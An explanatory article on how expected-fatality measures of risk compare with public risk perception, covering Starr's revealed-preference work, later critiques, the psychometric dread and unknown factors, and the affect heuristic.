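# Dread, unfamiliarity and the public's rejection of expected-fatality risk measures

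## Expected deaths as a measure of risk

Expected fatalities measures the danger of an activity or technology by the number of deaths it can be expected to cause, usually in a year. Engineers and regulators use it to compare hazards and to decide how much to spend on safety. Surveys since the 1970s have found that the public also tends to consider how much they dread a hazard, whether they can control it and how well anyone understands it. A technology can meet strong opposition even if its expected death toll is low, and nuclear power is the best-known example.

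A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a chemical, a machine or a flood. "Risk" can mean the harmful event itself or the chance of that event, as when a doctor speaks of a smoker's risk of lung cancer. Risk analysts often use the word to mean the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. If severity is measured in deaths, the risk is an expected number of deaths. Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the 17th century, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates this use of the word "risk" to the Reactor Safety Study, an assessment of nuclear accidents published in 1975. The encyclopedia describes it as the standard technical meaning in many disciplines today.

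To work out the figure, an analyst lists what could happen in a year, estimates the probability of each outcome and the deaths it would cause, multiplies the two, and adds up the results:

expected fatalities = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + … + (pₙ × dₙ)

Here p is the probability of an outcome and d is the number of deaths if it happens. If a dam has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a collapse that kills 200 people and a 1-in-10 chance of a smaller spill that kills 5, its expected fatalities are 2 + 0.5, or 2.5 a year. This is the average over a very long run of years, provided the probabilities are right.

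### Three hazards with the same number

Suppose a country has three hazards, each with 100 expected deaths a year. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Hazard | What could happen | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | About 100 riders die every year | 1 × 100 = 100 |
| A food additive | A 10% chance that it is toxic, in which case each year's consumption causes 1,000 fatal cancers some 20 years later; otherwise no harm | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 |
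| A new type of reactor | A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people | 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 |

By this measure the three are equally risky, so an official who could afford to remove only one would have no reason to prefer any over the others.

Over fifty years, all three risks average out to 5,000 deaths, but their possible outcomes differ. Cycling kills about 5,000 people, and hardly anyone doubts it. The reactor most likely kills no one, since the chance of fifty years without an accident is about 95%. In the remaining 5% of cases, the country loses a city's worth of people at once. The additive's 10% chance of being toxic does not recur each year, because the substance either is toxic or isn't. If it is, fifty years of use cause 50,000 deaths, many of them after someone finally notices the harm.

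The probabilities also come from different sources. The cycling figure comes from counting death certificates. The 10% for the additive is a toxicologist's judgement, and the 1-in-1,000 for the reactor is an engineer's calculation about a machine with no accident record. A figure of 100 expected deaths doesn't show whether the probability behind it was well measured or partly guessed.

The formula also leaves out who dies and how much choice or control they had. A cyclist chose to ride, gets the pleasure or the quick commute, and can slow down at a junction, whereas a person who lives downwind of the reactor may have chosen nothing and can do little about the risk. Injuries, abandoned land and the benefits of the hazardous activity or technology are not counted either.

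Some of these omissions are deliberate and defensible. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein take up the old question of how safety policy should weigh a single accident that kills N people against N accidents that kill one person each. The expected-fatality measure gives them the same weight. Many people feel that the single large accident is worse, but money for safety is limited, and a country that spends extra to prevent disasters has less left for preventing small accidents. If every death counts equally, giving disasters extra weight results in more lives lost overall.

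### What a single number is for

The simplest use of expected deaths is to compare risks. The common unit lets an analyst compare coal with nuclear power, or a road junction with a vaccine, which nobody could do with a list of different kinds of harm.

Expected deaths can also help divide a safety budget. Suppose one programme prevents a death for every $1 million spent and another prevents one for every $20 million. Moving $20 million from the more expensive programme to the cheaper one would prevent twenty deaths at the first while allowing one more at the second. Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk Within Reason* that American policy was full of such imbalances, and that until the country corrects them, it will keep spending too much and getting smaller health gains than it could.

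Regulators have also wanted a number to set limits. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, calls the acceptable level of risk perhaps the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies. By his account, it would give designers a clear target. A regulator could settle the argument over values once, when it set the standard, and its technical staff could then check compliance without a new political dispute over each plant. The public could see how well the authorities were protecting them without having to learn how a reactor works.

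Such limits often apply to one person rather than a whole population. Fischhoff's example is a rule that someone who lives at a plant's boundary for 70 years may face at most a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a particular emission. Multiplying each person's risk by the number of people who face it gives the expected deaths in the population. If a million people each faced the maximum risk under this rule, one death would be expected over the 70 years.

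But the limit does not account for why a person is at the boundary. In Fischhoff's example, a middle-aged worker who lives by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute faces the same one-in-a-million risk as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived.

In the 1980s, a court case about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, obliged the US Environmental Protection Agency to decide what risk was acceptable. The agency surveyed the health risks Americans face and the standards other bodies had set, and found no fixed level that suited every case. It listed factors that might matter, including how certain and reversible the harm is, how familiar the risk is, whether people take it on voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them, and the benefits of the activity and its alternatives. Fischhoff thinks the agency was right, because the risk people accept depends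 on what they get for it. They accept a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre when they are in a hurry, and put off a drive home until drunk drivers are off the road. In his view, a single limit for every technology makes sense only if someone has decided on principle to ignore everything else.

### Starr's answer to "How safe is safe enough?"

By the late 1960s, demand for a way to judge public risks was spreading quickly. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had headed the reactor builder Atomics International, was by then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a letter of December 1969, he listed the fields where people were asking for such a method: cars and aircraft, nuclear power, processed foods, pesticides, drugs, medical implants and flammable fabrics (Starr, 1969). He enclosed his own attempt at one, which had appeared that year in *Science*.

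In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr inferred which risks people accept from what they already do, such as driving, flying, skiing and using electricity, all of which kill some of them. He reasoned that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial, error and later correction. If an activity had proved too deadly for its benefits, people would have dropped it or made it safer, so the risks that remain should show what people are willing to accept. Economists call this method "revealed preference", because they infer what people want from what they do instead of asking them.

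For each activity, Starr estimated the risk as the death rate per hour of a person's exposure, and the benefit in dollars per person. Some benefits were hard to estimate. For electricity, he estimated that the country would lose about $1,000 of income per person without it, almost a quarter of US output per person. He then plotted risk against benefit to look for a pattern.

He found two that became famous. Accepted risk appeared to rise with roughly the third power, or cube, of the benefit. And people seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones for the same benefit; Slovic and colleagues illustrate the contrast with skiing and food preservatives. With R for accepted risk, B for benefit and k for a constant, the two results together are:

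involuntary: R = k × B³

voluntary: R = 1,000 × k × B³

If the risk people accept rises with the cube of the benefit, they will accept eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit. If they also accept 1,000 times as much risk from a voluntary activity as from an involuntary one with the same benefit, an involuntary activity must bring ten times the benefit before they will accept the same risk from it, because 1,000 is the cube of 10.

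Starr also suggested that people use the death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick for judging other risks. More people had begun driving as it became safer, and the risk had levelled off slightly below the risk from disease. He took that level to be the risk society actually accepts from driving.

Starr's scheme already goes beyond expected fatalities, because two hazards with the same death toll can differ a thousandfold in acceptability depending on whether people choose them. But he still counted only deaths as harm, and he knew this was a limitation.

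### The trouble with reading acceptance from the past

Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist with a column in the *Washington Post*, raised an early objection in January 1970, when he discussed Starr's calculation for nuclear power. Starr had estimated that conventional electricity caused four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and had assumed that a serious reactor accident would cause ten fatal cancers per million people. On those figures, a reactor with a million people living nearby could have such an accident every two and a half years and cause no more deaths than a conventional station.

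Lederberg thought this was the wrong comparison. A household can lower its risk of electrocution below the average by buying safe wiring and looking after its appliances, but nobody can do the same about a reactor. He wrote that he was not sure where he could emigrate to get away from the risk. He also complained that the analysis left out damage to unborn children and to genes, and that no one knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500.

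Starr replied within a week, in a letter from UCLA (1970), that Lederberg had misread him. His point was that the owners of an expensive plant would insist on far fewer accidents than the public seemed willing to tolerate, to protect their investment. He had not offered the death toll of conventional power as a target for reactors. He added that household wiring had no bearing on the choice between conventional and nuclear power, because people use electricity at home whichever kind of station supplies it. He granted that the wiring example was relevant to the difference between voluntary and involuntary risk, and that a full analysis would have to count disabilities and other losses as well as deaths.

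In the exchange over the purpose of his paper, Starr is more convincing. He described it as approximate and exploratory, and denied advocating any standard. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recount that he thought a technologist's job in a democracy was to measure the risk and leave the decision to others. But Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, noticed that people had begun to cite his formulas as if they were laws of human behaviour, and went back to his data to test them.

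Starr's findings mostly did not hold up when Otway and Cohen reanalysed his data. Part of his evidence that accepted risk rises with the cube of benefit came from miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their wages. Otway and Cohen pointed out that most of a miner's wage pays for the work, not the danger. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour as basic pay, the relation between risk and the remaining wage was close to a straight line. They then refitted Starr's points for social activities. The voluntary activities gave a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, one of which, natural hazards, had no measured benefit. Without it, the other three gave a power of about 6. Curves with such different slopes cross, so no constant factor of 1,000 separates voluntary from involuntary risks.

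The exponents 1.8 and 6 are not very reliable too, as Otway and Cohen acknowledge, because moving one data point changes them. For electricity, they estimated a benefit of about $100 per person from the industry's sales, whereas Starr estimated $1,000 from lost national income. If the cube law were true, this difference in method would change the acceptable risk of electric power by a factor of 1,000, as much as the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

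Better data might correct the curves, but it would not justify the underlying assumption that society has already found the right balance. Accident records show how many people died, but not what those people believed about the danger or whether they had any alternative. A smoker in 1940, for example, had not weighed the risk of lung cancer and accepted it. Otway and Cohen add that many things besides safety affect what people do. They note that car travel grew about sevenfold while real incomes grew about fourfold, so perhaps people drove more because they could finally afford a car. A balance that once suited people also may not suit their children, who know more and want different things.

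In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and others, uneasy about Starr's assumptions, began a line of research by putting his question to people directly in a questionnaire. In the surveys that Slovic and colleagues review, people tend to say that the present risks of most activities are unacceptably high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has settled on the risks it wants. This evidence is not decisive, because people can ask for more safety on a questionnaire without giving anything up. The same surveys support Starr's broader claim that people tolerate more risk from activities they find highly beneficial, but not the special place he gave to voluntariness, which turns out to be one influence among several.

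## How researchers measure perceived risk

The 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs became the model for later work on perceived risk, meaning how risky people say a hazard is when asked to rate it. Like Starr, the researchers wanted to know which risks people would accept, but they also wanted to know what makes a hazard seem risky. They used the psychometric method, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers then analyse which ratings are correlated.

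### The questionnaire

The 76 participants, all from Oregon, were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, or husbands of members. The researchers described the League as liberal and environmentally minded, so the sample was not representative of the country. Everyone judged the same 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, pesticides, bicycles, food colouring and home appliances.

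Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in August 2013, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Some participants rated only risks and others only benefits. Those rating risks were told to consider the chance of dying from each activity and ignore its benefits. They were to count everyone the activity might kill, so the risk of electricity included the deaths of coal miners. They ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. The scale had no upper limit. The instructions described the task as "difficult, if not impossible", and compared it to voting on a law about handguns or nuclear power, which people also do without having all the facts.

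The scores have no unit. A 50 for motor vehicles means that people thought them about five times as risky as the item they ranked least risky, which could differ from person to person. The researchers combined the scores using the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores of n people and takes the nth root. Scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 have an ordinary average of 370 but a geometric mean of 100, so one very high score has less influence on the result.

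Two small and very different groups, surveyed 35 years apart, ranked risks in much the same order. Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and dropped eight who clearly weren't reading the instructions. Of the remaining 75, only 33 rated risk. Their ranking of the 30 risks had a correlation of .83 with the ranking from 1978, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were near the top in both rankings, and vaccinations and food colouring were near the bottom.

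### From perceived risk to acceptable risk

Next, every participant said whether each activity was too risky, acceptable, or could be riskier. "Acceptable" meant that extra safety would not be worth its cost. Participants who answered "too risky" then wrote how many times safer the activity would have to be, and those who answered "could be riskier" wrote how many times riskier it could become.

The researchers turned these answers into an adjustment factor. "Eight times safer" counts as 8, "acceptable" as 1, and "could be twice as risky" as ½. Then:

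acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor

In the 2013 data, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50, and the people who had rated risks gave them an average factor of 7.9. Dividing 50 by 7.9 gives an acceptable risk of 6.3. Pesticides had a perceived risk of 31 and a factor of 0.7, which gives an acceptable risk of about 44. By this measure, people would accept more risk from pesticides than they thought they faced.

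In 1978, participants called for more safety in half of all their judgements and allowed less in only a tenth. The riskier an activity seemed, the larger the reduction people wanted, with a correlation of .66 among those who had rated risks and .75 among those who had rated benefits. Acceptable risk also rose with perceived benefit, which gave Starr's idea some support, but not much, because the correlations were only .42 and .31. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with the other, so even at .42, less than a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk goes with perceived benefit.

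Neither result held up in 2013. Perceived risk had little relation to how much safer people wanted an activity to be (.19 and .25), and benefit had no reliable relation to acceptable risk (−.19 and −.12). People wanted more safety in only 26% of their judgements. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of these activities had become safer through regulation and better technology. That could explain why people were more content overall, but not why their demands for safety were no longer closely related to their own ratings of risk.

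Some of the 2013 factors are also very odd. Participants wanted skiing and police work to be roughly 7 to 15 times safer, yet left smoking and handguns almost as they were. This is unlikely to be noise, because the people who had rated risks and those who had rated benefits agreed. It is hard to think of an attitude to danger that would produce such answers, but a mistake in matching answers to activities easily could. Fox-Glassman and Weber treat the figures as correct, and the published numbers can't show whether there was such a mistake. The failed replication therefore weakens the evidence for a link between benefit and acceptable risk, which was weak to begin with, but does not refute it.

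### Nine scales, two factors

In the last part of the questionnaire, respondents rated the 30 hazards on nine seven-point scales. They rated whether the harm comes at once or later, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and how likely a mishap or illness is to be fatal. They also rated how precisely scientists know the risk, how precisely the people exposed know it, whether people take it on voluntarily, whether skill or care can keep them safe, and whether the risk is new. On the dread scale, they rated whether people have learned to live with the risk and can think about it fairly calmly, or dread it at the level of a gut reaction. This scale's wording is about people in general, so someone with no fear of reactors could truthfully give nuclear power a 7.

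The scales overlap a good deal. For example, when people call a hazard voluntary, they also tend to call it controllable and well known. The researchers use factor analysis to find out how many separate things the nine scales measure. They average each scale over all participants, which gives every hazard nine numbers, and calculate how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the 30 hazards. The first factor is the weighted combination of scales that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in all nine. The second is the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest.

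Each scale has a "loading" on each factor, which is its correlation with that factor. Fox-Glassman and Weber give the loadings for both studies:

| High end of the scale | Factor 1, 1978 | Factor 2, 1978 | Factor 1, 2013 | Factor 2, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | .89 | .03 | .64 | .65 |
| Delayed | .70 | −.45 | .83 | −.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | .88 | −.39 | .98 | .03 |
| Not known to science | .88 | −.28 | .85 | −.10 |
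| Controllable | −.83 | −.24 | −.34 | −.88 |
| Old | −.87 | .14 | −.88 | −.31 |
| Catastrophic | .62 | .55 | −.18 | .85 |
| Dreaded | .67 | .60 | −.20 | .90 |
| Certain to be fatal | .11 | .91 | −.70 | .67 |

The sum of the squared loadings in a column shows how much of the variation that factor accounts for. For the last column, the sum is 3.3 out of a possible 9, or 37%. The first factor of 2013 accounts for another 47%, so two numbers per hazard preserve 84% of the variation in the original nine scales. The 84% measures how much the scales overlap. The share of perceived risk that the factors explain is a separate calculation.

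Researchers name the factors themselves, by looking at which scales have high loadings and choosing a label that seems to fit. The first factor from 2013 is high for hazards that are new, delayed and poorly understood, and became known as the unknown factor. The second is high for hazards that are dreaded, catastrophic and hard to control, and became known as the dread factor.

The contents of the two factors have shifted, however. In 1978, control and voluntariness belonged to the unknown factor, while dread and catastrophe were split between the two. By 2013, lack of control was among the strongest contributors to the dread factor, and involuntariness loaded equally on both. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples are too small to compare the loadings properly, but the 2013 pattern resembles what Slovic's group found in the 1980s, when lack of control also appeared in the dread factor.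 "Dread" scores from different papers may therefore not measure quite the same thing.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Risk Research*, points to the same two unsettled scales. It uses three survey datasets on how Americans saw the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox outbreak and the vaccines against each disease. Catastrophe, dread and fatality always grouped together, as did the two scales about knowledge, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the four subjects. For some hazards, then, a single dread score would leave out how much control people think they have.

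The scales also limit what a factor analysis can find, because people can only rate the qualities that researchers ask about. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey in which Earle and Lindell let people talk about industrial hazards in their own words. Nobody mentioned future generations, although people express concern about them when researchers include them on a scale. Slovic and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Johnson and Tversky had people directly judge how similar pairs of hazards were. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the usual scales were very different.

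### Which ratings go with high perceived risk

Slovic and colleagues report how each scale correlated with perceived risk when 95 laypeople rated 30 hazards. The correlations were strongest for fatality (.71) and dread (.68), and weaker for catastrophic potential (.30). Those for voluntariness, control and familiarity were all within .07 of zero.

Perceived control is a poor guide to perceived risk on a list this varied, despite the claim that people fear what they can't control. In the 2013 ratings, people considered motorcycles and handguns fairly controllable and nuclear power hardly controllable, but gave all three high scores for risk. Control could still affect how someone judges a particular hazard, but a correlation across 30 very different hazards is not a good way to find out.

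The results for unfamiliarity are harder to interpret. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's analysis, the two factors together explained about 60% of the variation in perceived risk. Risk ratings were about 4.4 points higher for each additional unit on the dread factor, but about 4.5 points lower for each additional unit on the unknown factor. The less people thought anyone understood a hazard, the less risky they rated it.

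The choice of hazards probably explains much of this. The least understood hazards include food colouring, food preservatives and spray cans, which few people expect to kill them, while handguns, motorcycles and fire fighting are among the best understood. The unknown factor in 2013 therefore also largely reflected low deadliness, with a loading of −.70 on fatality. A list with more new and potentially lethal technologies might well produce a different result.

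When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales separately, newness had the opposite effect. With the other eight held constant, a hazard one point newer scored about 14 points higher for risk. Being new and being poorly understood, which researchers usually combine as unfamiliarity, therefore affected the score in different directions. In the same calculation, a hazard one point *more* controllable scored about 15 points higher, and neither dread nor fatality had a reliable effect of its own. Such results are a reason not to rely on any one of these figures. With only 30 hazards and nine scales that overlap so much, there are few cases of, say, a new hazard that the people exposed to it understand well, so it is hard to separate one influence from another.

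### What experts mean by risk

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, compared the ratings of experts with those of League members, college students and members of the Active Club, a business and professional group. These are some of the ranks they gave, where 1 is the riskiest of the 30:

| Hazard | League | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
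| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The laypeople did not all agree either. Active Club members were much less worried about nuclear power than League members, and the students thought swimming was the safest thing on the list.

For 25 of the hazards, the researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths. The experts' risk ratings correlated .92 with these estimates, which suggests that they treated "risk" and "annual deaths" as the same thing. The instructions arguably encouraged this by telling people to consider the risk of dying. For the League, the students and the Active Club, the correlations were .62, .50 and .56.

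Researchers asked laypeople how many people each hazard kills in an average year, to check whether their risk ratings departed from the technical estimates because they misjudged the number of deaths. Laypeople's fatality estimates were somewhat similar to the technical ones, but their risk ratings departed from their own fatality estimates too. A person could think that a hazard killed few people and still rate it as very risky, so ignorance of the death toll cannot be the whole explanation.

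The researchers also asked how many times more people would die in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter gave answers implying 100,000 or more. *Rating the Risks* suggests that this expectation may account for most or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its annual deaths. Disasters mattered much less for most of the other hazards. For the League and the students, a combination of estimated deaths, the disaster multiplier, dread and fatality correlated .95 with their risk ratings.

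Part of the difference between experts and laypeople is about deaths in a very bad year rather than an average one. The rest seems to come from what they count as risk. All four groups gave similar ratings on the nine scales, and all put nuclear power at or near the bad end of almost every scale. The experts' ratings of risk, however, were unrelated to any of the nine. On the dread scale, participants rated only whether people in general felt dread, so the experts' answers don't show that they felt it themselves.

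### How well people estimate deaths

"Somewhat like the technical estimates" covers some very large errors. In an experiment that Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, describe, students estimated how many Americans die each year from 40 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000. These are some of that group's geometric means:

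| Cause of death | Deaths per year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 |

The students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They had the order roughly right, and their average estimates correlated .89 with the statistics on a logarithmic scale. The true figures range from almost nothing to well over a million, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Someone who knows only that cancer kills far more people than botulism would already do quite well.

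People also tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes and underestimate deaths from quiet ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease kills about 15 times as many. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) say this is likely because people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, and the news covers causes of death very unevenly. Two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The number of deaths the papers reported from each cause correlated with people's estimates at about .70. But the researchers note that the influence could run the other way, with newspapers printing what their readers already think is important.

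The wording of a question can affect people's estimates of risk as much as anything they know. *Facts vs. Fears* recounts an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor, who asked people how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die of it. The average answer was 393. They told another group that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many of those die. The average answer was 4,800, or 6 in every 100,000. The actual figure was 1 in every 100,000. Similarly, Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group of students that 50,000 people a year die on the roads and another that 1,000 a year die from electrocution. Most of the second group's estimates were lower. Surveys like these are a fair guide to which causes of death people think are more common, but a poor guide to how many deaths they have in mind.

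### Averages and individuals

Almost all the correlations so far compare group averages, so they are stronger than a typical person's judgments would produce. In the experiment on causes of death, the two groups' average estimates correlated with the true figures at .89 and .91, while the median individual's estimates correlated at .66 and .77.

Averaging has this effect because people's personal quirks cancel out. Suppose that each person's rating of a hazard is made up of a part that everyone shares and a part peculiar to that person. Across hazards, the shared parts of the dread and risk ratings have a correlation of .8. The personal parts are unrelated, and vary three times as much (measured by variance, the usual statistical measure of spread). Then:

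correlation between individual ratings = 0.8 ÷ (1 + 3) = .20

correlation between the averages of 95 people = 0.8 ÷ (1 + 3/95) = .78

Both figures come from the same invented data. For any single hazard, the shared part is the same for everyone, so people who dread the hazard more would not rate it as any riskier.

Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings of their 95 laypeople to see how far this was true of individuals. For each of the 30 hazards, they checked whether the people who gave it higher ratings for characteristics such as dread also gave it higher ratings for risk. They then averaged the results across the hazards.

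| Correlation of perceived risk with | Across 30 hazards | Within a hazard, average | Nuclear power | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | .68 | .19 | .24 | .07 |
| Fatality | .71 | .26 | .37 | .16 |
| Catastrophic potential | .30 | .11 | .32 | .08 |
| Control | −.07 | −.09 | −.14 | .10 |
| Desire for less risk | .81 | .43 | .58 | .48 |

Across hazards, dread is associated with about 46% of the variation in perceived risk. Among people judging the same hazard, the figure is less than 4% (a correlation of .19), and even for nuclear power it is only about 6%.

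Slovic and colleagues call this "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals, and give several reasons why the correlations would be low even if the theory were correct. People make careless mistakes. Some avoid the ends of a scale, while others with milder opinions use them freely. A correlation also requires ratings to vary. If everyone gives nuclear power a 7 for dread, dread cannot explain why some people rate it as riskier than others do, even if it strongly affects everyone's rating.

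The last of these explanations is the easiest to test, because researchers can choose respondents who disagree. Gardner and colleagues did this in a 1982 study of nuclear power, which Slovic and colleagues describe. Their 367 respondents included nuclear engineers, carwash attendants and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Many of the relationships found by comparing hazards did appear among these respondents. But nuclear power is unusually divisive, so the result may not apply to hazards that arouse less feeling.

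The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later argued that the method's success depended heavily on averaged data, which was one of his main criticisms of it. He also argued that the standard scales explained only a modest part of why one person sees more risk than another, and that they left out important factors, such as the feeling that a technology tampers with nature. Slovic and colleagues had already given the main reply to the point about averages. They began this research to explain why people treat some hazards differently from others, so they were willing to lose the differences between people to get a more stable picture of the hazards.

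That reply is a good defence of the original studies, but not of how people often use them. The studies support the claim that the hazards people dread most are, on the whole, the ones they rate as most risky. They give much weaker support to the claim that a person who dreads a hazard more than a neighbour does will rate it as riskier. Neither claim shows that dread *causes* a high rating, since people may come to dread a hazard because they think it is risky.

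To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary one quality of a hazard at a time. Slovic and colleagues propose doing this with invented hazards that cover every combination of dread, scientific uncertainty and catastrophic potential. Each person would judge the whole set, so researchers could work out how much weight that person gave to each quality. But some of the combinations may not exist in the real world, and people may find it hard to say how risky they would be.

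## How dread and lack of control change a judgement

Nuclear power scores near the top of the dread factor, but we can't tell from that score which part of the factor makes people rate it as risky. It could be the fear itself, the size of a possible accident, the likelihood that a victim dies, or someone else's control of the plant. The version of the factor in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* (Slovic and Weber, 2002) also covers harm to future generations and whether the people at risk share in the benefits. Which part is responsible matters in practice because engineers can make the worst possible accident smaller but can't give people who live nearby control of the reactor.

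### Separating the parts of dread

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, tried to separate some of these parts by reanalysing a survey from the late 1970s, in which 175 people rated 90 hazards. They kept 84 of the hazards and used regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. They ran it once to predict how much people dread a hazard and once to predict how risky they rate it. These are the effects of the six characteristics they kept in the end, measured in standard deviations:

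| Characteristic of the hazard | Effect on dread | Effect on perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to future generations | .57 | .77 |
| Immediate harm | .37 | .28 |
| Catastrophic potential | .21 | −.10 (not reliable) |
| Expected deaths per year | .05 (not reliable) | .37 |
| Pleasure to the user | −.38 | −.19 |
| Economic benefit | −.28 | −.14 |

Dread and perceived risk are different, although writers on the subject often treat them as the same. Catastrophic potential is associated with dread but has no reliable effect on perceived risk, while expected deaths reliably affect perceived risk but are not associated with dread.

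Gregory and Mendelsohn go too far in concluding that expected deaths do not explain dread at all, and that making a technology statistically safer may therefore do little for its public support. When they sorted every rating into low, middle and high, expected deaths were associated with dread (.23), and the effect of immediate harm mostly disappeared. Sorting the ratings may well give a better test for deaths, because a few hazards with enormous death tolls can otherwise dominate the result.

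Involuntary exposure correlated with dread (.39), but its effect was close to zero (−.03) when the other characteristics were held constant. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that involuntary exposure stands in for something else, such as whether the people at risk get any of the benefits. They left out control because they thought a risk manager could do little about it. Their model also has no measure of how certain a victim is to die.

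Catastrophic potential can be distinguished from gut fear, but gut fear could not be separated from certainty of death in Fox-Glassman and Weber's results. Control can be separated from dread for some hazards but not others.

### One feeling, two answers

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that a person's feeling about a hazard comes before the judgement of its risk and supplies that judgement. If people felt afraid only after concluding that a hazard was likely to kill, the fear would add nothing to the judgement. "Affect" here means a feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. On this account, the words "nuclear power" bring to mind images, each with a good or bad feeling attached. When asked how risky nuclear power is, people consult their overall feeling, which is much easier than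 working through accident statistics. They consult the same feeling when asked how beneficial it is.

This would explain why people in the surveys usually rate a hazard as less risky the more beneficial they think it is. That pattern is odd, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so actual risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. Gregory and Mendelsohn also found lower dread and lower perceived risk for hazards that bring pleasure or economic gain.

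Another possible explanation is that people weigh the risks against the benefits, then give their overall verdict whether they are asked about risk or benefit. To test this, Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half of them had 5.2 seconds for each rating. If the link between risk and benefit ratings came from careful weighing, time pressure should weaken it.

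The negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit was stronger under time pressure. Among people rating the same item, it averaged −.37 with a time limit and −.12 without one. For alcohol, the correlation was −.71 with the limit and .07 without. For nuclear power it was −.30 and −.07, but neither figure is reliable with fewer than 30 students in each group. The time limit wasn't very demanding, since the hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per risk rating and the others about 5.5. When the researchers compared average ratings across items, the correlation was nearly the same with the limit (−.80) as without it (−.75).

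Their other experiment is more convincing because it changed what people knew. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read about only one thing: high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The low-risk text on nuclear power described federal inspectors and plants built to resist accidents, and stated that the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. It did not mention benefits. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02.

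Many individual students did not respond this way. Across all the texts and technologies, the information changed the rating it was meant to change only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time, and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

The average effect has held up, however. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that the risk was high lowered ratings of benefit by about 1.0 point, and reading that it was low raised them by about 0.7. Reading that the benefit was high lowered ratings of risk by about 0.6. The theory also predicts that reading that the benefit was low should raise ratings of risk, but it did not.

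Efendic and colleagues suggest that a danger arouses feeling more readily than a missing benefit does. They also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. A reader could reason that the country wouldn't rely so heavily on a source of electricity unless it were fairly safe. Some people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". A mild dislike of food preservatives is also not the same as dread. But the experiments do show that people's ratings of risk depend partly on information unrelated to harm. Expected-fatality figures measure only harm, so two power stations with the same figure could get quite different risk ratings if one seemed more useful.

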